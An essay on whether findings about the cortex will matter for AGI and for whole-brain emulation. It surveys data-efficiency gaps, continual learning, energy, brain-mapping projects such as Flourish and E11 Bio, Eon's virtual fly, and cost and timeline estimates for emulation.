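In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that chess and calculus are easy for computers, while walking and catching a ball are extremely hard. Zador and colleagues think this is still true. They say no existing system can make an omelette in an unfamiliar kitchen, and they attribute much of the problem to robots' bodies, which are a separate matter from the cortex. A human fingertip has about 240 touch sensors per square centimetre, tendons store and release energy like springs, and the retina picks out edges and motion before any signal reaches the brain. Most robots are rigid, and separate teams design the body and the control system.

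Robots have improved a lot without much help from neuroscience. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Google DeepMind, November 2026) describes a humanoid robot that picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, Artificial Analysis (November 2026) had general-purpose language models control a simulated humanoid in ten tasks, and the best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. But robots still can't work reliably in unfamiliar places. A stranger's kitchen is much less predictable than a production line, and a household robot that failed once in every 25 attempts would often break things.

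Of the proposals for robots, prediction is the most closely tied to the cortex. Infants first watch, then learn what their own movements cause, and later experiment on purpose. Zador and colleagues suggest training robots in the same order, so that they learn to predict what their actions will cause. Engineers already build networks that do this, called world models. *Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap* (2026), a LessWrong post, describes Dreamer 4, which learned from 2,500 hours of recorded play to predict how the video game Minecraft responds to a player's actions. It then practised inside its own predictions and became the first system to obtain diamonds, a long and difficult task, without practising in the real game. Waymo and Tesla also train their driving systems in simulated worlds that neural networks generate.

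Engineers already have the general idea, so a cortical finding would have to add something more specific, such as how the brain predicts so well from so little experience. Neuroscientists are not close to agreeing on how it does this. Zador and colleagues acknowledge that direct evidence for predictive coding in the brain is still contested.

It is also unclear how much robots matter for AGI. Fellous and colleagues hypothesise that general intelligence requires a body, partly because every agreed example of an intelligent agent has one. But those examples share other features too, such as breathing, so they can't alone show which features are necessary. An AI system that did all the cognitive work people do, but no physical work, would still be AGI in the sense used here.

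### Unfamiliar situations

ARC-AGI-3 is a good test of brittleness. It is a set of game-like environments in which the player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment, but the best models scored under 1%. Eight months later, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize's results in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). Both are general-purpose models, and neither is an attempt to copy the cortex.

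Zador and colleagues also argue that current AI has no sense of what it doesn't know, so it makes things up. Some models do this far more than others. Artificial Analysis measures how often a model guesses when it can't answer a factual question correctly. In its autumn 2026 tests, GPT-6.2 Astra guessed in 59% of these cases and Google's Gemini 4 Argon in only 4%. Such a large difference between models of the same general kind suggests that the problem depends at least partly on how companies train them, and that engineers can reduce it without a new mechanism from the brain.

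### Learning after training ends

A deployed AI model usually keeps the same parameters until its maker replaces it, whereas a doctor learns from every patient. Fellous and colleagues point out that a language model has only two speeds of learning: a long, expensive training run, and then use, which doesn't change its parameters. Updating the model is difficult because a network trained on new material tends to overwrite what it learned before. Engineers call the attempt to avoid this loss "continual learning".

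The brain seems to deal with it by splitting learning between two systems. The hippocampus can store an event after one or a few exposures, while the neocortex changes slowly and picks out what many events have in common. During sleep the hippocampus replays recent events, and the neocortex gradually learns from them, mixed with older material. This theory dates from 1995, and the hippocampus, which does the fast learning, lies outside the neocortex.

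Engineers have also tried a mechanism from the cortex itself. When a mouse learns a skill, some synapses in its cortex grow stronger and stay that way while it learns other things. In 2017 James Kirkpatrick and colleagues at DeepMind cited this evidence when they introduced a method that protects a network's most important weights:

L = L(new task) + (λ/2) × Σ Fᵢ (wᵢ − wᵢ*)²

Here wᵢ* is the value of a weight after the old task, Fᵢ estimates how much the old task depends on it, and λ sets the strength of the protection. Weights that mattered a lot to the old task become harder to change. One network learned ten Atari games this way without forgetting the earlier ones, although ten separate networks scored higher. Kirkpatrick and colleagues derived the formula from Bayesian statistics, so findings about the cortex encouraged their work more than they shaped the formula.

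The rival approach is to give the model new information without changing its weights. Models can search documents, and their context window, the text they can process at once, has grown from thousands to millions of tokens (words or fragments of words). Zador and colleagues call these methods workarounds, because the model loses all that information when the window is cleared.

A million-token context window holds about 770,000 words, or about 16 days of the language a person experiences. This comparison uses an estimate cited in *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) that people experience about 350 million words by college age, or roughly 48,000 a day over twenty years. Such a window is plenty for most single tasks, and searchable notes extend it, but it holds much less than the years of practice that make someone a good surgeon or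 manager. This weakness seems real, and of the three it is probably the one where discovering how the cortex stores things for decades would help most. But engineers could also settle for retraining their models often.

### The data gap in numbers

People learn language from far less text than AI models do. Estimates of how much less vary. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) uses 100 million words by age 13, with a range of 50 to 200 million, while *Once Upon a Time* (2025) allows up to a billion. Take the figure of 350 million words by college age. At 1.3 tokens per word, that makes 455 million tokens. The largest open models listed in the LessWrong post trained on 15 to 40 trillion:

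15 trillion / 455 million ≈ 33,000

40 trillion / 455 million ≈ 88,000

A large model is therefore trained on between 33,000 and 88,000 times as much language as a young adult has heard and read. According to the post, most of this gap comes from unfair comparisons, and closing the rest requires no major new ingredient. The post's corrections differ greatly in size, so they should be considered separately.

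**Repeated practice.** People go over their memories, awake and asleep. Language models mostly see each text once, because new text has been easy to get. Training on the same text up to four times works almost as well as training on that much new text, which would reduce the gap from 88,000 to about 22,000. Steven Byrnes, who thinks the brain's algorithms are more efficient, objects in the comments that a person replaying a memory takes in nothing new and could have spent that time on new experience. He therefore thinks replay does little to excuse how much more text the models need.

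**Size.** Larger models need less data, and the brain has about 150 trillion synapses. The post compares this with a rumoured 10 trillion parameters for Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which would make the brain 15 times larger if one synapse counts as one parameter. A formula that Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2022 shows how much that should help:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

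L is the model's prediction error, N its number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the error that no model could avoid, and the other constants come from experiments. With the constants that Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues corrected in 2024, a model with 150 trillion parameters would need about 16 trillion tokens to match one with 10 trillion parameters and 40 trillion tokens, which reduces the data by a factor of only 2.5. Even an infinitely large model would need about 10 trillion tokens. The formula may fail this far outside the tested range, but it gives little support to the idea that size explains the gap. Even with both size and repetition, the machine would still need nearly 9,000 times as much data.

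**Other senses.** A child also sees, hears and touches things. The post estimates that each optic nerve has about a million fibres that carry some 10 bits a second each, and that the second eye adds 20% because both eyes see nearly the same scene. Over 200 million waking seconds up to age 12, this comes to:

1,000,000 × 10 × 1.2 × 200,000,000 = 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits

A corpus of 40 trillion tokens, at about 4 bits each, contains 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits. By this measure, the child gets 15 times more data than the model.

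Byrnes replies persuasively that people blind from birth are just as intelligent as anyone else, even though he estimates that vision supplies more than 99% of the information that reaches the brain. If losing nearly all of the data has so little effect on general ability, the number of bits is a poor measure of how much useful data a child gets. He adds that a fair comparison would also count the images that AI models train on.

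Evolution gives a newborn brain some initial structure, but the human genome can hold at most 6 billion bits (about 3 billion base pairs at two bits each). The text corpus contains about 27,000 times as much, so a newborn can't have inherited anything close to that much information. It could have inherited a good learning rule, a useful layout and a set of goals, which researchers hope to find in the brain.

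Adults bring years of experience to any new task. In 2018 Rachit Dubey and colleagues found that people needed under two minutes to finish a simple video game, but over twenty when its ladders, monsters and other familiar objects were disguised. Experience explains why a teenager can learn to drive in about thirty hours and a network that starts from nothing can't, but not how the teenager learned so much in the first seventeen years. Byrnes points out that no existing algorithm could spend 18 years in virtual worlds, books and videos and then learn to drive in thirty hours. The post's author thinks it 60% likely that a much larger version of an existing game-playing system could drive as well as a person after about two years of real driving.

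That system, EfficientZero V2, learns a model of a game and plans inside it. After the equivalent of two hours of play, its average score on 26 Atari games was well above the human baseline. But it did very badly on some of them. In Private Eye, where rewards are rare, it scored 100 and people scored about 70,000. On nine of the games, people beat every learning system in the comparison.

### What children do differently

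The cleanest way to test the gap is to give a model the same words as a child. Michael Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, did this for vocabulary. He used parents' reports on 1,841 children who were learning English, Norwegian or Japanese, and fitted a model in which a child's ability θ grows with age t:

θ = ξ + κ × log(t / a₀) + log H

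The odds that a child says a given word are e^(θ − δ), where δ is the word's difficulty. ξ is the child's basic efficiency, a₀ is a reference age, and H is the number of waking hours in a month or similar period. The important number is κ, which sets how fast the odds rise with age. If κ is 1, every hour of language counts the same, and the odds double when the child's age doubles. Frank found values of κ between 10.6 and 13.3. At 10.6, doubling the child's age multiplies the odds by about 1,550.

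He then trained small language models on up to 24 million words of speech to children, roughly what a three-year-old has heard. The models' κ stayed near 1, meaning they learned about as much, in proportion, from each extra word as from the one before, while the children kept getting better at learning.

This is good evidence that unfair comparisons don't explain the whole data gap, but weaker evidence that the cortex has a special algorithm. Frank suggests that children's memory and processing speed improve as they grow, and that they use the language they already know to work out new words. The models got no information from tone of voice or from seeing objects. Parents' reports also partly measure how well a child can speak. Large models do learn a new word or notation from a single example, but only after far more training than a child gets. *Baby Scale* (2026) trained models on transcripts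 of individual children's daily lives. The models' grammar improved acceptably with more data, but their grasp of word meaning and knowledge of the world improved more slowly than in models trained on synthetic text. Sight and touch should help most with learning meaning.

Marblestone suggests in his interview with Dwarkesh Patel that any area of cortex may be able to predict any part of its input from any other part, which could give it an advantage over current AI. For example, a listener who missed the fourth note of a melody can guess it from the notes on both sides. A language model learns mainly to predict the next token from the earlier ones. For a ten-note melody, a next-note predictor learns to answer ten questions, one for each position. But if each note can be given, predicted or ignored, there are 3¹⁰ − 2¹⁰ = 58,025 different questions with at least one note to predict. If the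 cortex learns to answer all of them at once, it may learn much more from each melody.

Nobody knows whether the cortex works this way, and engineers can already train networks to fill in blanks. When Patel asked why they couldn't just do more of that, Marblestone replied that it may be the answer. His main hunch is still the brain's built-in goals and rewards, most of which would come from brain regions below the cortex.

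Engineers are also finding their own ways to save data. In one method from 2026, a network first trains on simple artificial patterns that contain no language, then learns from real text 1.4 to 1.6 times faster. In another, a model writes new documents based on pairs of related ones in its training data. This gave up to 60% of the improvement that 20 times as much real text would have given. *Once Upon a Time* reports that in the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train models on child-sized data, the most promising gains came from changes to the network's design and training goal. These savings are small compared with a data gap of tens of thousands of times, but until recently companies had little reason to look for them.

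### Energy

Zador and colleagues estimate that training a leading language model takes about 50 gigawatt-hours of electricity. A brain running at 20 watts uses about 3.2 megawatt-hours in 18 years, so training one model takes as much energy as about 16,000 brains use from birth to adulthood. But a company can train a model once and then run many copies of it. If the copies together do the work of more than 16,000 people, training takes less energy per worker than a brain uses while growing up.

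Electricity is a small part of the cost of a training run that uses 50 gigawatt-hours. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity costs $4 million, and Zador and colleagues put the whole cost of such a run at hundreds of millions. Epoch AI (September 2026), in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, estimates that the largest operating site has 946 megawatts for its computers, enough to supply the energy for that run in a little over two days. Electricity limits how many data centres companies can build and how widely people can use AI, but it seems unlikely to prevent engineers from building AGI.

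The cortex saves energy largely by keeping few of its neurons strongly active at once. Peter Lennie estimated in 2003 that its energy supply can support perhaps 1%. It also stores its memories in the same synapses that do the computing, while ordinary chips spend much of their energy moving numbers between memory and processor. Neuromorphic chips copy both features. In The Transmitter's *How neuromorphic computing could improve AI* (2026), Mihai Petrovici explains how they could make AI and brain simulations run faster and use less power. Zador and colleagues hope that in ten to twenty years a machine will match one of today's large computing clusters on less than a kilowatt.

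The claim that transformers use all their billions of parameters at every step is less convincing, because many large models no longer do. DeepSeek-V3, released in 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them, about 5.5%, for each token. A small network chooses which groups of parameters to use. Engineers developed this technique to save computation, and they didn't need measurements of the cortex to do it. Special chips could still save a lot, especially in robots and phones, but as with spiking networks, little of the benefit would come from anything specific to the cortex.

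### Who is betting on the brain?

The largest recent bet is Flourish. Tech Times' *Jeff Bezos Bets On Flourish, A $500 Million Startup* (2026) reports that it raised $500 million in June 2026 at a valuation of $2.5 billion. Bezos committed about $50 million, then nearly doubled it. The founders are Thomas Reardon, a neuroscientist who created Internet Explorer and later sold a brain-interface company to Meta, and Rob Williams, a former Amazon executive. Williams pitched the idea to Bezos in December 2025 with a press release written as if the product already existed, according to the Wired story quoted in Slashdot's *Jeff Bezos Is Funding a Wild Hunt for the Brain's 'Core Algorithm'*.

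Flourish wants to map real neurons and their connections, find the brain's "core algorithm", and build a system called Cortex AI that runs on 20 to 50 watts. Flourish had not shown a working system when it raised its funding. The plan assumes that the cortex has one core algorithm and that a wiring map would reveal it, and neuroscientists dispute both assumptions.

Marblestone's proposal is smaller and more cautious. His organisation, Convergent Research, supports E11 Bio, a non-profit that is trying to make brain mapping cheaper. The Wellcome Trust estimated that a complete map of one mouse brain would cost several billion dollars. E11 hopes to reduce this to the low tens of millions by replacing electron microscopes with light microscopes, which also let researchers see which molecules are present at each synapse. A human brain is about a thousand times larger, so at $20 million per mouse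 brain, mapping one would still cost about $20 billion. Marblestone, one of the best-known supporters of brain mapping for AI, is interested largely in regions below the cortex. He would rather map a whole mouse brain, the human hypothalamus and brainstem, and the brains of several mammals with different social instincts, which he expects to cost hundreds of millions to a few billion dollars.

The Astera Institute, which employs Byrnes, has started a project based on the work of Doris Tsao, a neuroscientist who studies how the cortex recognises faces and objects. Tsao wants to build vision systems that need less training because they have built-in assumptions that objects have surfaces and can hide one another. This would test ideas about the cortex more directly than a wiring map does. It also goes against Sutton's advice to let networks learn such things from data. If the systems work at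 scale, that will be good evidence that his advice has limits.

None of these projects has yet produced an AI system that outperforms conventional ones, but most are too new for that to be strong evidence against them.

### Would a discovery come in time?

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind and once argued for learning from the brain, expects AGI within two to three years, according to The Free Press Journal (October 2026) in *'It's Soon'*. His co-founder Shane Legg gives a 65% chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028, Digg (November 2026) reports in *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*. Both men work for a company that sells AI, and such forecasts have often been wrong. If Legg is right, a discovery about the cortex that engineers can use only in 2028 or later has at most a 35% chance of coming before minimal AGI.

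Before a discovery about the cortex can improve AI, researchers must collect the data, work out what the circuit computes, turn that into an algorithm, and show that it still helps in a very large model. These steps are slow. MICrONS took ten years to go from its call for proposals to a published map of a cubic millimetre of cortex, and its main result so far is a wiring rule that ordinary artificial networks learn by themselves. Zador and colleagues think a rough model of a whole mouse brain is feasible within five years, a primate brain in about ten and a human brain in about twenty. If Hassabis's forecast is right, AGI will arrive before even the mouse model.

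Marblestone acknowledged to Patel that brain mapping is "not super practical and relevant" if the most aggressive forecasts of when AGI will arrive are right. He guesses that AGI is about ten years away, partly because language models look so unlike the brain, and he thinks detailed maps could make a difference by then.

People usually reply that current methods may stall. Zador and colleagues point out that nearly all the money in AI goes into one kind of design, and that the field will need new ideas whether that design reaches its limit in three years or fifteen. Some of the steps could also go faster than in the past. The MICrONS data already exist, and AI tools now do much of the analysis. Engineers can spread a working idea very quickly. One commenter on the LessWrong post notes that reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers became central to every leading model within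 a single year, 2025.

A stall in AI progress would strengthen the case for cortex research only if AI lacked something that the cortex has and that engineers couldn't find sooner on their own. Faster AI tools speed up engineering as well as neuroscience. AI scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1% to 79% in eight months, which is evidence against a stall, though the test uses a simulated world where practice is easy to get. AI has improved less at learning from little data and learning on the job, and if progress does stall, it will most likely be there. A discovery about how the cortex learns could then be very valuable, but probably only if AGI is still most of a decade away.

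## What does brain emulation need to know about the cortex?

Engineers can ignore most of what neuroscientists measure in the cortex if they are building AGI, but not if they are emulating a human brain, because an emulation has to behave like the original and for the same reasons. In *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, djbinder divides the work into two tasks. Scanning means finding out which neurons in a particular brain connect, through what type of synapse, and how strongly. Functionalisation means working out the rules by which neurons and synapses respond and change. An emulation needs both, because it applies those rules to the wiring of a particular brain.

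Researchers would have to scan every brain they wanted to emulate, but they might have to work out most of the rules only once, since people probably differ more in their wiring than in how their synapses work. A finding about one type of cortical synapse could therefore help with every later emulation.

### Why the details matter

To copy the patch of cortex that predicts melodies, an emulator needs each neuron's firing threshold, the delay on each connection and the strength of each synapse. It can't safely replace missing measurements with averages. In 2002 Jorge Golowasch, Eve Marder and colleagues simulated many versions of a neuron that all fired in the same pattern despite having different mixtures of ion channels. Averaging the mixtures produced a neuron that fired in a different pattern. This is a problem for emulation if the first models combine data from many animals, as Max Schons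 expects in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026).

A scan of a human brain also produces far more data than an emulation would use. Storing about 100 bits for each of 170 trillion synapses would take 1.7 × 10¹⁶ bits, or roughly 2 petabytes. The raw images would take up about 500,000 times as much. Yet electron microscope images, which show the shapes of cells in shades of grey, leave out information an emulation needs, such as which receptor proteins a synapse contains. Expansion microscopy can help identify these proteins. Researchers soak the tissue in a polymer that swells it up to about 20-fold in each direction, so that an ordinary light microscope can resolve synapses, and they can then stain particular proteins. Both methods need dead tissue, so they capture a brain at a single moment.

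### From milliseconds to weeks

Within a few milliseconds, a neuron combines its inputs and either sends a spike or doesn't. Physiologists understand this part well. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published equations for the spike in 1952, based on the giant nerve fibre of a squid. Models of whole brains often use a simpler version, the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron:

τ × dV/dt = −(V − V_rest) + R × I

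V is the cell's voltage, V_rest is its resting value, I is the incoming current, R is the cell's resistance and τ sets how fast charge leaks away. When V reaches a threshold, the model registers a spike and resets V. Researchers still disagree about how much detail a neuron model needs. A model that also represents the neuron's branches takes roughly 100 times as much computing and would need more data from the scan for every cell.

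Over hundreds of milliseconds to seconds, a synapse that has just been active becomes weaker or stronger and then recovers. The standard description of this short-term plasticity comes from the cortex. In 1997 Misha Tsodyks and Henry Markram recorded from pairs of connected neurons in slices of rat cortex. They treated the synapse as a store of signalling chemical, x, from which each spike releases a fraction u. Between spikes the store refills:

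x(t) = 1 − (1 − x₀) × e^(−t/τ)

x₀ is the amount left in the store just after the last spike, and τ is the recovery time. Suppose u is 0.5, τ is 800 milliseconds and four spikes arrive 50 milliseconds apart. The synapse passes on signals of 0.50, 0.27, 0.15 and 0.10. After two seconds of rest, the store is more than 90% full. In the melody patch, such a synapse would respond much less to a rapidly repeated note than to the same note after a silence.

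Lasting changes in strength take minutes to hours. Markram and other colleagues found in 1997 that timing matters for these too. In rat cortex, a synapse grew stronger when the sending cell fired about 10 milliseconds before the receiving cell, and weaker when it fired about 10 milliseconds after. Modellers usually write the change in strength as:

Δw = A × e^(−Δt/τ), if the sending cell fires first

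Δw = −B × e^(−Δt/τ), if the receiving cell fires first

Δt is the time between the two spikes, while A and B set the size of the change. Rules like this fit the laboratory experiments that produced them, but nobody knows whether they hold for the irregular activity of a working brain. Sleep, stress, hormones, drugs and genes all affect what a brain retains, and the formula includes none of them. djbinder expects that an emulation with slightly wrong rules might start out as a good copy and then drift, much as a drug that affects learning can change a person.

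Synapses also form and disappear over days and weeks. Much of the evidence comes from the cortex, because it lies near the brain's surface, where researchers can watch it through a microscope in a living animal. In 2009 Guang Yang, Feng Pan and Wen-Biao Gan followed dendritic spines, the small bumps that carry most excitatory synapses, in the cortex of mice. New experiences produced new spines, and a small fraction of these survived long enough to support lifelong memories. But such microscopes show only a few labelled branches, and they don't show how strong each synapse is or which cell is on the other side. Nobody has yet tracked changes in the complete wiring of even a small patch of cortex.

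Most current brain models leave out lasting plasticity, and a model with fixed connections can't form new memories. When an emulated patch of cortex receives a new tune as input, the notes set off activity and briefly weaken some synapses. Once the activity dies away and the synapses recover, the model keeps no trace of the tune. Henry Molaison, who lost much of both hippocampi in an operation in 1953, could hold a conversation but formed almost no new memories of events. He could still learn new movements with practice, which an emulation with fixed connections could not do.

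To find the missing rules, researchers could grow neurons of a known type, stimulate them, preserve them after a set time and measure what changed. djbinder puts the cost at roughly $100 million for a million such measurements and $5 billion to $10 billion for a hundred million. The AI model Claude wrote most of the appendix behind these figures, so they are rough. Nobody knows how many measurements are needed to find the rules, and nobody has tried to learn the full set for even one type of neuron.

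### The shortage of data

In their 2025 report on brain emulation, Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that models lack data more than anything else. Research on the worm *C. elegans* supports this. The worm has about 300 neurons, far fewer than the roughly 2,000 simple model neurons that a single computer chip from the 1980s could run. Researchers have had a map of its wiring since 1986 but still don't have a good model of the whole animal.

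Recording neurons' activity is the hardest part. Microscopes can now follow about a million neurons in a mouse's cortex about 20 times a second, or 20 million readings a second. Following all 70 million neurons in the mouse's brain 200 times a second would take 14 billion readings a second, 700 times as many. Light also doesn't travel far through brain tissue, and electrodes damage the tissue. Zanichelli and colleagues don't expect anyone to record every neuron in a mammal's brain in the foreseeable future. They want researchers to learn how to predict a neuron's behaviour from its shape, connections and molecules, which can be measured after death.

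Mapping has improved much faster. The original worm map cost about $16,500 per neuron in 2025 dollars, while recent maps of small animals cost about $100 per neuron. A summary of *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025) shows the cost falling towards $1 by 2030. Mammal brains are harder to map because their neurons are larger and have more branches. According to Schons, a person needs 20 to 30 minutes to correct the computer's tracing of a fly neuron, but 40 hours or more for a mouse neuron. That correction alone costs about $1,000 per rodent neuron. To map a whole brain for about a billion dollars, the total would have to fall to $10 per neuron for a mouse and one cent for a human. Google's tracing program PATHFINDER reduces the manual work about 80-fold, which would cut the $1,000 correction cost to $12.50 if the saving held across a whole brain.

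Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. They recommend starting with animals that have under a million neurons, such as fruit flies and young zebrafish. Researchers could record, map and model the same small brain, then remove details from the model one at a time to see which ones matter. According to the summary, such a project would cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. The Transmitter's *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience* (2026) proposes starting even smaller, with a model of the worm built from its molecules.

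This is a sensible order, but details that turn out not to matter in a fly could still matter in a human cortex. None of these animals has a neocortex, and many of the worm's neurons don't use spikes.

### Worms, fish and flies

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring map | Neurons recorded at once | Most complete models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | 300 | Complete, for several animals | About half | Crawling towards a chemical |
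| Young zebrafish | 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, tracing unfinished in 2025 | 70–80%, about once a second | Eye control, holding position in a current |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | Complete | Large regions, seldom cell by cell | Feeding and grooming |
| Mouse | 70 million | About 0.2% of the brain | About 1% | 230,000 neurons of visual cortex |
| Human | 86 billion | Less than a millionth of the brain | Tiny samples from patients | All neurons, with guessed wiring |

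The most advanced worm model, BAAIWorm, came out in 2024. It includes 136 of the worm's neurons, with 14 types of ion channel, and controls a simulated body that crawls in a realistic zigzag. When its makers removed the synapses, the model could no longer move forward properly. But they could check only five of the neurons individually against recordings, and they adjusted the synapse strengths until the activity looked right.

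Experiments on the worm also show how much a wiring map can miss. Francesco Randi and colleagues stimulated neurons one at a time and measured the effect on others, covering 23,433 pairs. Signals often didn't travel as the map predicted, partly because neurons also release chemicals that act outside synapses. No model yet includes these chemicals. But worms rely on them unusually heavily, so a wiring map may predict signals better in a cortex than in a worm.

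In zebrafish, structure has predicted function at least once. Ashwin Vishwanathan and colleagues mapped about 3,000 neurons in the brainstem of one fish and used the number of synapses between two cells to estimate the strength of their connection. With a very simple model, they correctly predicted how strongly different groups of cells in 20 other fish would respond to eye position.

Researchers can also skip mapping the wiring and train a network to predict neural activity from earlier activity. Quilee Simeon and colleagues did this with recordings from 284 worms and could predict roughly the next 20 seconds. They estimate that predicting about two minutes would take recordings from about 8,400 worms.

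The best-known fly model, which Philip Shiu and colleagues published in 2024, uses the complete map and leaky integrate-and-fire neurons. The researchers silenced most of the virtual brain so that it wouldn't interfere, then activated the sugar-sensing neurons. The activity spread to the neurons that control feeding, much as it does in real flies.

### Eon's virtual fly

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company where Shiu is head of engineering, announced that it had "uploaded" a fly. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, the company claimed a complete emulation with more than 125,000 neurons. Its video showed a fly walking towards food, stopping to clean its antennae, and eating.

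Eon Systems makes more modest claims in its own technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026). The team combined Shiu's brain model with a published model of the visual system and a published virtual body. Every 15 milliseconds, the software turns events in the virtual world into activity in sensory neurons, updates the brain model, and reads a few of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands from a fly's brain to its body. The team chose by hand how strongly each of those few should affect the virtual body, and separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, move the legs. The team calls the visual activity "decorative" because it barely affects what the virtual fly does. The model largely lacks learning, hunger and hormones.

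The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* describes a pointed reply that Bing Wen Brunton of the University of Washington and colleagues released two weeks after the announcement. They connected a simulated worm's nervous system to a virtual fly's body and used reinforcement learning to train a network between the two, and the fly walked. Srinivas Turaga of the Janelia Research Campus thinks that any random network might do as well when connected this way, and Benjamin Cowley of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory recommends randomly wired brains as a standard control.

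So a realistic walk is no evidence that Eon's brain model is accurate. The link from sugar to feeding is better supported, because Shiu's group had compared it with real flies before anyone added a body. Shiu told The Transmitter it was fair to say that the model is "not a full blown copy of a fly". He also co-wrote *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), which discloses on its website that he owns shares in Eon.

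They also list there what a minimal emulation needs: nearly all the neurons, an accurate wiring map, different cell types, and activity on the timescale of spikes. Eon's fly comes fairly close to this standard, which does not require learning. Schons's own list in *Building Brains on a Computer* is stricter and includes hormones, some non-neuronal cells, and changes in wiring. No animal has yet been emulated to that stricter standard.

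### Models of the mouse and human cortex

The most detailed attempt to model a patch of cortex comes from the Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle. Its model of the mouse's primary visual cortex has about 230,000 neurons. Yazan Billeh, Anton Arkhipov and colleagues built it in 2020 in two versions with the same connections, one with branching neurons and one with simple point neurons. The two produced similar firing rates, which suggests that the simpler neurons may be good enough for some purposes in emulation. However, the test only covered firing rates during vision. It didn't cover learning, where branches could matter more. The researchers had to generate the connections from statistical rules because nobody had mapped the whole patch.

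In 2024 a team at Fudan University simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,000 graphics chips, at 1/120th of real speed. The team estimated the wiring from an MRI scan of one researcher's brain, and such scans are far too coarse to show single cells. Each model neuron had only about 600 synapses, a fifth to a tenth of the real number. The project showed that computers can simulate this many model neurons, but not that the result behaves like anyone's brain.

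Other groups train AI models to predict the brain's responses directly. The MICrONS project's network, trained on the responses of several mice watching videos, also predicted responses to moving dots and noise, and needed little new data to adapt to another mouse. According to The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026), Meta, Stanford University and Neuralink released or started building similar models of mouse or human brains that year, and several teams are spending tens of millions of dollars in the hope that more data will keep improving them. Brunton and Patrick Mineault disagree in a published debate about whether such a model would help explain the brain.

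Even a perfect predictor of this kind would be a simulation, not an emulation, but it could help with functionalisation by estimating the activity of neurons that nobody can record. Models trained on human brain scans are less useful for this, since each point in a scan averages the activity of many thousands of neurons.

### What a human emulation would cost to run

djbinder estimates the computing cost from a model in which each neuron has five compartments and each synapse follows the rule of Tsodyks and Markram. The computer updates everything 10,000 times a second. At about 8 operations per update, each synapse needs 80,000 operations a second:

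170 trillion synapses × 80,000 = 1.36 × 10¹⁹

86 billion neurons × 3.45 million = 0.03 × 10¹⁹

The total is about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, 98% of them for synapses. An H100, a high-end Nvidia AI chip, can do about 67 trillion operations of this type a second, so the emulation would need about 209,000 chips, even if they never had to wait for data.

A fact about the cortex makes this much cheaper. Its neurons fire only about 1 to 5 times a second on average, so almost all of those updates change nothing of interest. If the computer updates a synapse only when a spike arrives, djbinder expects the whole simulation to need 10 to 50 times less computing. Memory then becomes the limit, because the chips have to hold the state of every synapse whether or not it is active. The central estimate is 20,000 chips at $2 an hour each:

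20,000 × $2 = $40,000 per hour

That is about $350 million for a year of experience in real time. But the memo also puts the data for the synapses at 3 to 5 petabytes, and each chip holds 80 gigabytes:

3 petabytes / 80 gigabytes = 37,500 chips

5 petabytes / 80 gigabytes = 62,500 chips

At the same price, these would cost $75,000 to $125,000 an hour. Twenty thousand chips hold only 1.6 petabytes, so the lower figure depends on compressing the data, mainly by deleting the weakest synapses. djbinder acknowledges nobody has tested this in a detailed brain model.

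An emulation of the cortex may need to include synapses that seem inactive. In 2022 Dimitra Vardalaki, Kwanghun Chung and Mark Harnett reported that about 30% of the protrusions they examined on neurons in the visual cortex of adult mice were thin filaments with "silent" synapses, which pass on almost no signal until the right activity switches them on. Leaving them out might not change what an emulation does in its first minute, but it could reduce its ability to learn.

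### When do experts expect it?

Schons thinks researchers could build a good emulation of a fly or young zebrafish within three to eight years. If that works, he expects a convincing mouse model in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and the first human model by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He calls these figures optimistic. The costs could be off by a factor of ten, and the human model could arrive 20 to 50 years later. It would be a model of a generic human brain, without any particular person's memories.

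Neuroscientists in general expect it to take much longer. In 2025 Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues published a survey of 312 of them, both memory specialists and researchers from other parts of the field. The median respondent expected an emulation of the worm around 2045, a mouse around 2065 and a human around 2125. So the median respondent expects the worm, which has 300 neurons, to take longer than Schons allows for a fly.

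About 70% of the survey's respondents agreed that long-term memories are stored mainly in the pattern and strength of connections between neurons, but there was no consensus on which physical features matter or how finely a scan would need to resolve them. The median respondent gave about a 40% chance that someone could extract a memory from a preserved brain, and about the same chance that a preserved brain contains enough information for an emulation. Schons and his colleagues know the new tools better than most of these respondents, but people who choose to work on a project tend to be optimistic about it. A date between the two estimates seems most likely, and the forecasts for humans depend heavily on whether anyone funds the work.

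### Which cortical findings have helped?

Most of the recent progress in emulation has come from better tools. Faster electron microscopes, expansion microscopy and AI-based tracing lowered the cost of wiring maps, and none of them required anyone to understand what the cortex computes. Carboncopies, a non-profit that promotes brain emulation, credits electron microscopy with most of the past decade's progress. The most complete models are also of animals without a cortex.

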